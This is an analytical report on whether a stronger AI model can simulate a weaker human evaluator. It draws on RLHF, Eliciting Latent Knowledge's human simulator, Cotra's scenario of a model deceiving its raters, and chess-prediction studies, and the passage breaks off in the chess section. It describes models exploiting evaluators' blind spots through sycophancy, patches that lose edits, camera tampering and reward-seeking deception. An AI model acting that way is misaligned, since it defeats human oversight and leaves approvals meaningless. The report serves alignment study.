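# Whether a more capable AI model can fully simulate a weaker human evaluator

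## What it means to simulate an evaluator

Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants train them partly on human judgement. People rate a model's answers or pick the better of two, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people favoured. In this report, an evaluator is a person whose judgement is used to train or test a model, and a verdict is whatever that person gives in response (a score, a choice, an approval or a refusal).

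Evaluators make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are regular enough for a model to learn. It therefore matters for AI safety whether a model more capable than its evaluator could predict how that person will judge any answer, including which flaws the person will overlook.

### How verdicts train a model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to predict human verdicts. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and train the language model to produce answers that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert also describes a newer method in which the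 reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Reward models exist because people are slow. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. Asking a person about everything the system did would have cost far too much, so a network stood in for the person, who judged less than 1% of the system's interactions. If the network assigns the two clips total rewards r₁ and r₂, it puts the probability that the person prefers the first at

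exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If a reward model assigns two clips rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. That assumption lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. Such a reward model already simulates the evaluator, but it is separate from any simulation the language model may learn.

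Some developers train without a reward model. Cursor, a code editor company, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes using these responses directly in training. In its simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%. Tab therefore gets more reward if it can tell whether p is above 25%, and Jackson and colleagues presume that it forms some such estimate internally, although nobody builds a separate predictor of the programmer. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

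The evaluator's weaknesses can pass into the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards. The new version flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes combined and says user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. A trial with a small number of users had looked good before the launch, which is unsurprising if those users also preferred agreement.

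### A reviewer and her blind spot

Suppose a reviewer scores patches, or proposed changes to a program, from 0 to 10 and approves anything that gets 7 or more. She reads the changes, runs a couple of simple tests and looks at the style, but she never checks what happens when two people save the same record at the same moment. A patch that silently loses one of the edits looks finished to her, and she approves it. A blind spot is a kind of flaw that an evaluator reliably fails to notice or penalise, and lost edits are one of hers.

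Suppose a coding model trains on a human evaluator's scores. Even if the model has no idea how she judges, training will sometimes reward it when it happens to write a patch that loses edits. A model that can predict her verdicts could take care where she looks and cut corners where she doesn't, even on a task she has never scored. Her approval would then be much weaker evidence that the patch works. A more careful evaluator would catch more lost edits, but Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that more thoughtful evaluators would only shift a capable model's incentive towards manipulating them, since they have weaknesses of their own.

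### Exact, probabilistic and usable simulation

"Simulating the reviewer" could mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement depends on which one is at stake.

*Exact simulation* means predicting every single verdict correctly. For each patch, on each day, the model knows whether she will approve.

*Probabilistic simulation* means giving the right probability for each possible verdict, without predicting which one occurs. Suppose the evaluator would approve a certain borderline patch 70% of the time. A model that puts the chance of approval at 70% has simulated her perfectly in this sense, but if it predicts approval, it will still be wrong 30% of the time. Jackson and colleagues describe the same limit for Tab, writing that sometimes even perfect knowledge and reasoning would not reveal what the user will do next.

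*Usable simulation* means predicting an evaluator's verdicts well enough to raise approval by exploiting her blind spots. This can require very little knowledge of her. Suppose the model badly misjudges how harsh she is and has learned nothing about her taste in style, but has learned that she doesn't mark patches down for losing edits. It can't predict her score for any patch, and all its probability estimates are wrong. It can still leave out the protection against simultaneous saving and spend the effort on tidy comments, which she does notice. It only needs to predict correctly that she is more likely to approve the worse of two patches.

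Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a rough simulation of human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The evaluators were computing students who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. A pilot study had shown that the students relied on simple tests, about 2.4 per program, so the simulation rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one student and another and 0.49 between the students' verdicts and actual correctness. This pass-or-fail rule is far from an exact simulation and doesn't produce probabilities, but training on it raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

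A model can also predict the reviewer well without being able to exploit her. If she had no blind spots, it could predict her every verdict and have nothing to exploit. More realistically, it might predict her verdicts well on ordinary patches but never learn that she ignores simultaneous saving, because none of those patches involves it. High average accuracy is weak evidence that the model can predict her verdicts in the few unusual cases where she has a blind spot.

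### Predicting, reasoning alike, and wanting to exploit

A model can correctly predict an evaluator's verdict without reproducing her reasoning. It might predict that a code reviewer will approve a patch from the patch's length and the neatness of its comments, without simulating how she reads code. The difference shows only when circumstances change. Suppose she approves a patch that loses edits. She may have missed the defect, or she may have seen it and thought it too minor to hold up the work. Predicting approval is correct in both cases. But if her manager then tells her to refuse any patch with a known defect, that prediction remains correct only if she missed the defect.

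AI reviewers can approve faulty work either because they miss the defect or because they notice it and approve anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) covers reviews by Claude models of plausible but wrong patches. One of the models, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. These results don't show how often human reviewers make either mistake.

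The ability to predict a verdict doesn't imply an inclination to exploit it. A model could know that the reviewer overlooks lost edits and still write the protection against them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to measure this inclination separately. They call it reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the person or program that scores its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, one implying that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other implying that it rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

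When the copies were made from a late version in a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the first broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. If the documents were equally convincing to both versions, the grader's preferences influenced behaviour more later in the run. Because the experimenters planted the beliefs, the result doesn't show how well either version could have worked out a real evaluator's preferences on its own.

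Exploitation can even occur without foresight. Cursor also trains a coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, found that it had begun to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it never wrote. They describe this as the agent recognising a loophole, but plain reinforcement would produce the same habit, since asking questions went unpunished. The programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues may likewise have come from reinforcement alone. Usable simulation, as defined above, is judged by results, so a habit that tracks the evaluator's weaknesses can count. But a habit formed on one reviewer's blind spots may be useless with the next reviewer, whereas a model that can reason about people might find the new reviewer's blind spots before anyone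 has scored it.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that a stronger system could simulate a weaker evaluator has four premises. Cotra's essay contains most of the material for them, though she does not number them this way.

1. The stronger system has, or can infer, what the evaluator knows.
2. Knowing more does not stop it from working out what someone who knows less would conclude.
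3. The verdict depends only on things the system can learn.
4. Training supplies enough data and enough pressure to learn them.

The conclusion is that the system can reproduce the evaluator's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. A 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge draws on the same idea in describing a "human simulator", a system that answers with what a human would believe after seeing the evidence.

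In the reviewer's case, the first premise looks fairly safe for anything written down, because the model has read the manuals and style guides she learned from and a great many reviews by people like her. Cotra adds that feedback itself shows what people look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. The second premise requires the model to see the patch as it looks to someone who will never think of simultaneous saving, even though the lost edit may be glaring to the model. The third fails if she refuses a patch because a colleague told her over lunch that the feature is cancelled, or because it is late on a Friday. For the fourth, thousands of scored patches could provide the data, and every extra approval provides some pressure. Whether they provide enough is an empirical question. Cursor's engineers, who have good reason to want a good simulated user, report that a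 person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

The grade of simulation determines how fully the argument's premises must hold. Exact simulation requires the third premise to hold without exception, because a single remark the evaluator hears at lunch, which the model has no access to, can make a prediction wrong. For probabilistic simulation, the model must correctly estimate how often such things happen and in which direction they shift the evaluator's judgment. Usable simulation is possible even if all four premises fail to a considerable degree, as long as the model correctly identifies one of the evaluator's blind spots.

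Cotra compares the model to a university student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays. The student can write to please the professor without knowing whether the mark will be a 68 or a 73. This comparison supports usable simulation well but gives very little support to exact simulation.

### Three parts of a score

The third premise is easier to test if one first splits a score into parts. When a reviewer scores a patch on a given day, write

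score = shared part + personal part + occasion noise.

The shared part is the score that evaluators in general would give the patch. The personal part is how this reviewer consistently differs from the others. She may be stricter about every patch, or dislike long functions more than her colleagues do. Occasion noise is whatever makes her score the same patch differently at different times. Researchers could separate the three parts by having several reviewers score the same patches twice, far enough apart that they forget their first scores, such as some weeks.

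Suppose the shared part accounts for 0.5 of the variance in scores, the personal part for 0.3 and occasion noise for 0.2. These numbers are invented to keep later calculations easy, and real shares will differ from task to task. They aren't outlandish, though. If the three parts vary independently, two reviewers' scores correlate at the shared part's fraction of the variance, which is 0.5 here, and the judgments of the students who evaluated programs for Wen and colleagues correlated at 0.63.

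METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows that professional reviewers disagree too. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 47 human-written patches that those projects had accepted months or years before. The maintainers did not know where the patches came from. They accepted only 68% of them, though on average they rated the patches about 90% of the way to acceptable. Some of the refusals must reflect the reviewer's personal standards, and some must reflect how the reviewer happened to judge that day. Others may come from the set-up, since the maintainers worked on old versions of the code and without their usual automated checks. A single round of reviews can't separate these causes.

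The shared part can include mistakes about the true quality of the patch. If every reviewer overlooks lost edits, for example, that mistake is in the shared part, and a model could exploit it while knowing only how people in general judge code. A mistake that only this reviewer makes is in her personal part, and the model has to know something about her to exploit it.

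## The argument from superior capability

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the most careful version of the argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out to do its task but does not report. They wanted a training method that would make a model report this knowledge, but kept finding that the same training could produce a human simulator instead.

### The SmartVault

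Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many defences for its owner to operate well, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a *predictor*, a network that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict those judgements. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video people would judge good.

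Some of those action sequences are far too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The owner approves because the video looks perfect. As in the example of the code reviewer and the lost edits, the flaw lies outside what the evaluator looks at.

But the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show instead of the room. So the developers add a *reporter*, a part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on people's answers in easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so people are sure what happened. They hope the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a strong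 AI does things that nobody can follow.

### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

To see how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of facts and how they depend on one another. Each fact is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node also has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes that point to it. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the matching table entries:

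P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Going forwards, from causes to effects, is easy. The hard part is inference, which goes backwards from an observation to whatever best explains it.

The numbers in one of their appendices make a convenient small net. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. An evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the vault stops him and a 1% chance that it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. In both cases the video would show the diamond in place, so she expects to see such a video about 2% of the time. If she sees one, she should put the chance of tampering at about 50%.

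Suppose the vault's actions include reading one location in the computer's memory over and over. This can corrupt neighbouring locations and, eventually, the camera feed. The predictor has learned this, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49% when it finds such a pattern. The evaluator can see the repeated reading but doesn't know that it matters, so her estimate stays at 1%. If the video then shows the diamond, the predictor's net implies a 99% chance of tampering (0.49 divided by 0.495), while hers still implies 50%.

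Suppose someone asks the reporter whether the vault tampered with the camera. A *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has inferred, puts it into the evaluator's terms and reports a 99% probability that it did. This translation can take some work because the evaluator and the predictor may represent the diamond's location differently. She may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a separate node for every point in space. The translator would have to search those points for the diamond and then check which of her descriptions fits.

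A *human simulator* ignores nearly all of this. It works out what the evaluator would infer from the video and the actions alone, and answers 50%. The direct translator instead gives the answer she should believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator can start to give different answers very suddenly. The Alignment Research Center, which published the 2021 report, later held a competition for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* include a case in which a robber puts a screen showing a film of the untouched room in front of the camera. He does this ten times, each time taking half as long as the time before. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching could notice. The direct translator answers much as it did for the ninth attempt. The human simulator, which reported the diamond gone the first nine times, now reports that it is safe.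 To answer like this, it needs to model the point at which the evaluator can no longer detect the trick.

### Why the labels favour simulation

In the easy cases used for training, people's beliefs about what happened are correct, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Which one training produces depends on which kind of network it finds more easily, and Christiano and colleagues say that this isn't obvious.

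Mistakes in the labels shift the advantage to the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and mistake a fake diamond for the real one in ten of them. The direct translator will report that the diamond is gone, contradicting those ten labels, while the human simulator will repeat the mistakes and match every label. Training to match the labels will therefore favor the simulator, because it better accounts for how the labels came about.

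This holds for any mistake that the simulator can reproduce. If a tired labeller occasionally presses the wrong button for reasons unrelated to the video, both reporters get those labels wrong and neither gains an advantage. Christiano and colleagues accordingly write of *systematic* error in their appendix on data errors, although they say in their main text that any human mistake would favour the simulator.

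How few mistakes would be few enough? Their appendix estimates that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 labels to learn, the error rate must be well below one in 10,000. Collecting a billion labels without a single mistake would take an error rate of about one in a billion. They think that this may be achievable with enough care, and suggest several ways of getting there:

- penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better
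- train an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong, so that she withholds judgement in doubtful cases
- find the few labels that push the reporter towards simulation, and check them again or throw them out.

The critic is an odd remedy here. Its proponents expect the job to be fairly easy, because an AI that can predict both the truth and people's judgements must already have a clear model of how people reason. That claim is much of what the argument from superior capability is meant to establish.

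Christiano and colleagues set data errors aside because training can favor the simulator even when the labels are perfect. That suits their purposes, but ordinary human feedback is far from perfect. A model has a lot to gain from learning the mistakes of evaluators like the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues, if those mistakes follow a pattern.

### What it costs to simulate a person

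A model that could simulate an evaluator might still not learn to, because people are complicated. The simulator has to contain everything the evaluator believes about how the world works and a way of reasoning from those beliefs, while the translator only needs a mapping between her concepts and the predictor's. If developers penalised complexity in training, they might therefore get the translator.

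The translator's complexity, however, depends on the AI, while the simulator's depends on the evaluator's model of the world and so stays the same as the AI grows. The translator may have to connect "there are two people in the room" to a description in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how complicated that could become. For a large enough AI, imitating the evaluator would be simpler than translating for her.

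One worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off under fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block, and they think in terms of objects. They know, for example, that one sort of object has five cells and moves diagonally. To say whether such an object is present, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, but the simulator needs only people's rules of thumb. If the objects were ten times as large, the translator's patterns would be about ten times as long, while the rules of thumb would grow more slowly.

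Computing time is harder to settle. Perfect inference in a person's net is intractable, because it would take more computing than is practical. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone who understands encryption has, in a sense, all she needs to infer the original text, but nobody could carry out the inference. The simulator can therefore only approximate, and a better approximation takes more computing. The translator has an advantage because it can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues consider penalties on computing time more promising than penalties on complexity, though they can't show that such penalties work. The translator would have no such advantage with an encrypted message, because neither reporter could decode it.

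Sometimes the evaluator's belief is even easier to predict than the truth. Suppose a very competent robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if he can do it undetected. Once the camera is rigged, the evaluator clearly won't believe the diamond was stolen, although the robber may or may not steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could stop there and say that the diamond is safe.

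A model may also have already learned much of what it needs to simulate a human evaluator. The predictor has to predict scenes with people in them, so it needs some model of how people behave. If developers train the reporter jointly with the predictor, Christiano and colleagues think it almost inevitable that the reporter will reuse that model. They avoid relying on this, since a reporter could learn to simulate people from scratch. For a language model trained on millions of reviews, though, reuse seems more natural.

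One idea in the prize competition was to detect simulators by comparing the reporter with a model known to predict people. The Alignment Research Center replied that training could produce a simulator scrambled so that it no longer looks like a simulator, and that this could still be simpler and faster than translation. The reply holds only if simulation was much simpler and faster than translation before the scrambling, which the Center assumes.

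### What remains of "fully"

If fully simulating an evaluator means performing perfect inference in her model of the world, no AI can do it. The evaluator cannot perform perfect inference either, so it would be a poor way to predict her verdict.

Suppose the vault's camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of if she looked for them. Christiano and colleagues use this case to show that labels from a better-informed operator would not rule out a bad reporter, but it also bears on simulation. An observer thinks of three vulnerabilities, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera, when in fact someone used a fourth. Perfect inference in her Bayes net would check all hundred and find the one that was used. A simulator that reasoned this well would wrongly predict that she reports the tampering.

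An evaluator may miss a flaw for two reasons, and a simulator needs very different information to predict each. She may lack a concept needed to see the flaw. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses a fact about transistors that no human understands to corrupt memory under conditions that look harmless. She won't find it however hard she thinks, and a simulator can predict this without knowing anything about her habits. Or she may have the concept but not think of it. The reviewer who approves patches that lose edits probably understands simultaneous saving when someone mentions it. To predict her approval, a model has to know both what she knows about code and what comes to mind when she reads it.

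This suggests that greater capability helps most with the first sort of flaw. The further a model's understanding exceeds the evaluator's, the more flaws it can find that she can't recognise. Predicting oversights of the other kind takes evidence about people's attention, which greater programming skill can't replace.

The SmartVault also leaves out most of what makes real evaluators hard to predict. Christiano and colleagues treat everyone as having the same net, at least for much of the discussion. The reporter has access to the same video and actions on which the person bases her answer. Her performance doesn't vary from day to day, and she learns nothing from colleagues. Under these conditions, a model needs only enough computing power to simulate her exactly. These simplifications are fair for finding out whether a training method can fail, but they make the SmartVault unsuitable for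 judging how predictable an actual evaluator is.

### A worst case is not a forecast

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way of training an honest reporter, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which it fails. The situation has to be consistent and physically possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. For example, if the predictor could work like a Bayes net, a method that fails on Bayes nets counts as a failure.

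"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks methods that work however capable AI becomes, so a worst-case standard suits its purpose. The human simulator shows that a model trained on people's answers could end up simulating those people, but not how often this would happen. The paper considers it plausible at first sight that simple training would produce a truthful reporter after all. The predictor already has to understand the situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

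The Alignment Research Center's competition also leaves the question open. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to those that got past all the counterexamples it had listed so far, but it had further counterexamples to the winning proposals. This is some evidence that simulators are hard to rule out, but people only had to imagine how each proposal could fail, and nobody trained a reporter to see what it would do.

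### Whether predicting a mistake is harder than making it

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argued against the view that a model trained to predict human writing could never become more intelligent than the humans who wrote it. His argument doesn't depend on any particular design.

He argued that predicting a particular text is generally harder than producing one of the same sort. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote it only had to pick the primes and multiply them. A model that predicts the list from left to right sees the product first and has to work out the factors, and no known method is practical for doing this when the primes are large. Similarly, a person can make a mistake without trying to, but predicting it requires knowing her well enough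 to say which mistake she will make.

He compared such a predictor to an actress who plays you and guesses your errors correctly. She can do this without being as error-prone as you are. The comparison is a good answer to one worry about simulating weaker evaluators, that a model which sees a flaw can't also represent someone who doesn't. The model can see the flaw and still predict that the reviewer will miss it.

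But if predicting a reviewer's mistakes takes more ability than making them, as Yudkowsky argues, then a model slightly better than the reviewer at her own job may still be unable to predict them. His most extreme example is a mind that hears someone making up nonsense words, has perhaps read everything that person ever posted, and gives a 20% probability to the exact word they invent next. He said he wasn't claiming that the models of the time could do this. The example shows how much there would be to predict, but not that a model trained on prediction will come close to predicting all of it.

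Christiano's reply was largely about that gap. He agreed that a perfect predictor of human text would be far more capable than a human. But models are nowhere near perfect, so the difficulty of perfect prediction is little evidence of how capable they are. He asked readers to imagine a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which is extraordinarily hard. A player who ignores the encrypted move and chooses at random still wins a third of the time, and a trained model might do no better. Likewise, a model rewarded for predicting every verdict won't necessarily learn to do so.

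He also asked where a model's useful thinking comes from. The model might understand a subject for itself and use that understanding to predict what people will write. Or it might gain its understanding by copying the steps people go through, so that it reaches right conclusions for the same reasons they do. He thought current models did a good deal of this copying. A model that had learned to judge code by copying reviewers' steps would overlook lost edits just as the reviewers do, and would correctly predict their approval without detecting the problem.

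Another critic pointed out that a system with limited resources should treat systematic and random errors differently. Systematic errors come from a regular process, and imitating that process is often the simplest way to predict them. Random errors are like lottery numbers, and a mind that could predict them would be so far beyond anything we can picture that we could learn nothing from it about real systems. A sensible system would not waste effort trying to predict them.

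I think this distinction matters more than anything else in the exchange.

An evaluator's random errors rule out exact simulation, but not probabilistic simulation. A more capable model could also still predict the evaluator's regular blind spots, which are the errors it would gain from exploiting.

Yudkowsky had argued earlier that human raters make predictable, easily described errors, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts the errors. Christiano and colleagues discuss an older version of this argument, in which the best possible classifier of a set of labels always models the person who assigned them as well as the thing she was labelling. They don't dispute the logic, but they answer that developers may be able to remove or tolerate enough of the errors, and that training's bias toward one kind of network over another looks like the deeper obstacle. The argument also applies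 only to the best predictor, and a trained network may be cruder, particularly if a mistake is rare in its data.

### A model that learns its raters' psychology

Cotra's 2022 essay describes how a model might learn about its evaluators during training. In the essay, an imaginary company called Magma trains a model called Alex first to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate people working at a computer, and finally to get high rewards on a wide range of difficult tasks, many of which people score.

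Cotra argues that Alex would acquire what she calls situational awareness, an understanding of what it is, how its training works and who is responsible for its rewards. She expects a fact such as "I am a machine learning model" to be as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall. The psychology of its trainers would be only somewhat less obvious, and Alex would understand it at least as well as Magma's engineers do. Evidence for all this appears throughout the training data in many forms, so Alex could learn it without brilliant deduction. Censoring all of that evidence would make Alex much less useful.

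She then asks which behaviour would earn the most reward. Alex could be honest, or it could do whatever makes its work look best to the evaluators. The two earn the same only if training contains no case in which Alex could see that deceiving an evaluator would earn more reward. If there are a few such cases, Alex does better by watching for them. This has the same structure as the argument about the two reporters, who score equally well if the labels are perfect, while the simulator scores higher if the labels contain systematic mistakes.

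A commenter on the essay doubted that the pressure would amount to much. The commenter argued that Alex will already have learned habits that please people before it understands its situation, and that most of these habits will keep working afterwards. Thinking explicitly about reward would then help only in rare cases, such as when an operator makes an error. Cotra replied that in almost every complex task, a model could do slightly better by telling evaluators what they want to hear, playing to common biases or covering up small shortcomings. They disagree about how often a model can fool evaluators and by how much, which one can measure for a given task.

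Cotra's conclusions about Alex depend on how capable she assumes it to be. Alex can do frontier science without help, and she infers from this that it can work out how its evaluators think. This is reasonable if the two abilities go together, but a model might be excellent at chemistry and mediocre at predicting how a tired reviewer will react. Cotra wrote in 2022 that the models of the time lacked the awareness and creativity to behave as Alex does. The later experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives her some support, though the experimenters supplied information that Alex would have to find out for itself.

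### Which premises the texts support

Cotra gives the most support for the premise that a stronger system knows, or can infer, what the evaluator knows. She names the sources from which it could learn this and explains why they would be hard to remove. Christiano and colleagues largely assume the premise. In their counterexamples, the simulator already contains the person's model of the world, and they take an AI's ability to predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question as a sign that it understands what it is being asked.

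The human simulator is the best support for the premise that knowing more doesn't prevent a system from working out what someone who knows less would conclude. It provides a procedure for doing so, in which the system takes only the evidence the person has and reasons from it as she would. Yudkowsky's actress example illustrates the same point less formally. Neither shows that trained models do this well, and the hundred vulnerabilities show that reasoning from what a person knows isn't enough to predict what she will notice.

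None of these writers shows that an evaluator's verdict depends only on things the system can learn. Christiano and colleagues assume this in the SmartVault example by giving the reporter all of the person's evidence. Yudkowsky assumes a mind that already knows you well enough. Cotra focuses on biases that many people share, and for those the premise need not be fully true. The critic who compared random errors to lottery numbers in effect rejects the premise, at least for exact simulation.

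The premise about training requires both pressure to learn evaluators' systematic mistakes and enough data to learn them from. Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Cotra all give good reasons to expect the pressure, because a model that learns these mistakes matches the labels better or earns more reward. They mostly assume there will be enough data. Christiano's encrypted game shows that this assumption can fail, because a player has every incentive to predict the opponent's move but may still learn nothing about it.

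## Whether greater ability brings the power to predict weaker performers

Chess is a good place to test two premises of the argument: that a stronger system can infer what a weaker performer knows, and that its own knowledge doesn't stop it from predicting what that performer will do. Chess is one of the few activities with a numerical measure of strength, a rating that changes with every game. Computers have outplayed every human since about 2005, and free websites have recorded more than a billion games between amateurs.

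### Engines and ordinary players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often chess programs pick the move a person played. They sorted games from the website Lichess by the players' ratings into nine levels, from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average is 1525). They excluded opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. About 500,000 positions remained at each level.

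Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Programmers usually weaken it by limiting how far ahead it searches, but this doesn't make it play like a weak human. All fifteen versions in the test matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best predictor even for fairly weak players.

The chess engine Stockfish picks the move it evaluates as best, without trying to predict what a person would play. It scores a match whenever the person plays the same move. Many good moves are obvious, such as taking back a piece, so matches are fairly common. Limiting the search makes Stockfish play worse, but it doesn't make its mistakes resemble human ones. Three of the deeper-searching versions differed a good deal in strength but matched human moves at almost the same rate.

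Leela, an open-source chess engine, learns by playing against itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested copies saved at different stages of that training. The weakest never matched more than about 26% of human players' moves, while the strongest reached 46%. Greater strength therefore helped, since an engine that plays almost at random predicts players poorly. But no version predicted players at one level much better than players at another. One version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

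McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained the same kind of network to predict the next human move. They made nine versions, called Maia, each from 12 million games at one rating level. Maia matched between 46% and 53% of human moves. Within the range of ratings used for training, every Maia predicted moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela, and each did best on players near its own level. Maia learned from human games, while Leela learned from games against itself. The amount of data doesn't explain Maia's advantage, because 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength.

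When the researchers let Maia look ahead a little before predicting a move, as a strong engine would, its match rate dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points. Showing it the previous six moves by each side raised the rate by about 3 points.

The newest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves on a set of 884,049 positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used the same network design for Maia-3, which was trained on human games, and for part of an engine that beat Stockfish in several tournaments, which was trained on games Leela had played against itself. So a design that suits strong play can also suit predicting weaker play, but it needs different training games. Maia-3's advantage over earlier predictors was larger for higher-rated players and smallest for the weakest.

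The same comparison includes GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model, which matched 53.7%. That is more than the original Maia or its successor Maia-2, though unlike them, GPT-3.5 was given the earlier moves of the game. It probably learned how ordinary players move from game records in its training text, which is some support for the idea that a general model learns how people perform without being deliberately taught.

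These rates look low partly because people are inconsistent. As *Maia-2* (2024) points out, the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position, so the highest possible match rate is far below 100%.

### Learning one player's mistakes

Maia predicts how chess players of a given rating tend to move. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether training on one person's games would improve predictions of that person's moves. For each of 400 players, they took a Maia network and continued its training on that player's games. On average, the personal models predicted their player's moves correctly 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the Maia nearest to the player's rating. The gain depended heavily on how many of the player's games were available for training.

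| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, personal training did harm, probably because the network memorised accidents of a small sample.

The personal models were better at predicting moves of every quality, including blunders, which are moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They could also identify which of the 400 players had played a given set of 100 games. The researchers ran all 400 models on the games and chose the one with the most correct predictions. This identified the right player 98.3% of the time, and 98.9% when they used only the blunders. Mistakes were slightly more distinctive than good moves, as one would expect if good players find the same good moves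 but make different mistakes.

This is encouraging for predicting a particular evaluator's blind spots, but the amount of data is a problem. Five thousand games contain roughly 200,000 moves by the player, and no code reviewer will ever score that many patches.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the data needed to about 20 games, or 800 moves. They first trained Maia-2 on players with very long records, so that it learned how individuals differ. A second network then found which of these players a newcomer most resembled. The model started from a weighted average of their profiles and adjusted only that profile to fit the newcomer's moves. The match rate rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Skipping the first stage and training directly on the newcomer's few games achieved almost nothing. A busy evaluator could plausibly give 800 verdicts, but a model would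 also need long records from many similar evaluators.

### Representing a threat and predicting that someone will miss it

A network that predicts a weak player's blunder can also predict the best move, which the weak player misses. Maia-2 is a single chess network with a setting for the player's rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest setting and the best move at higher ones. The board and the network's weights are the same at each setting.

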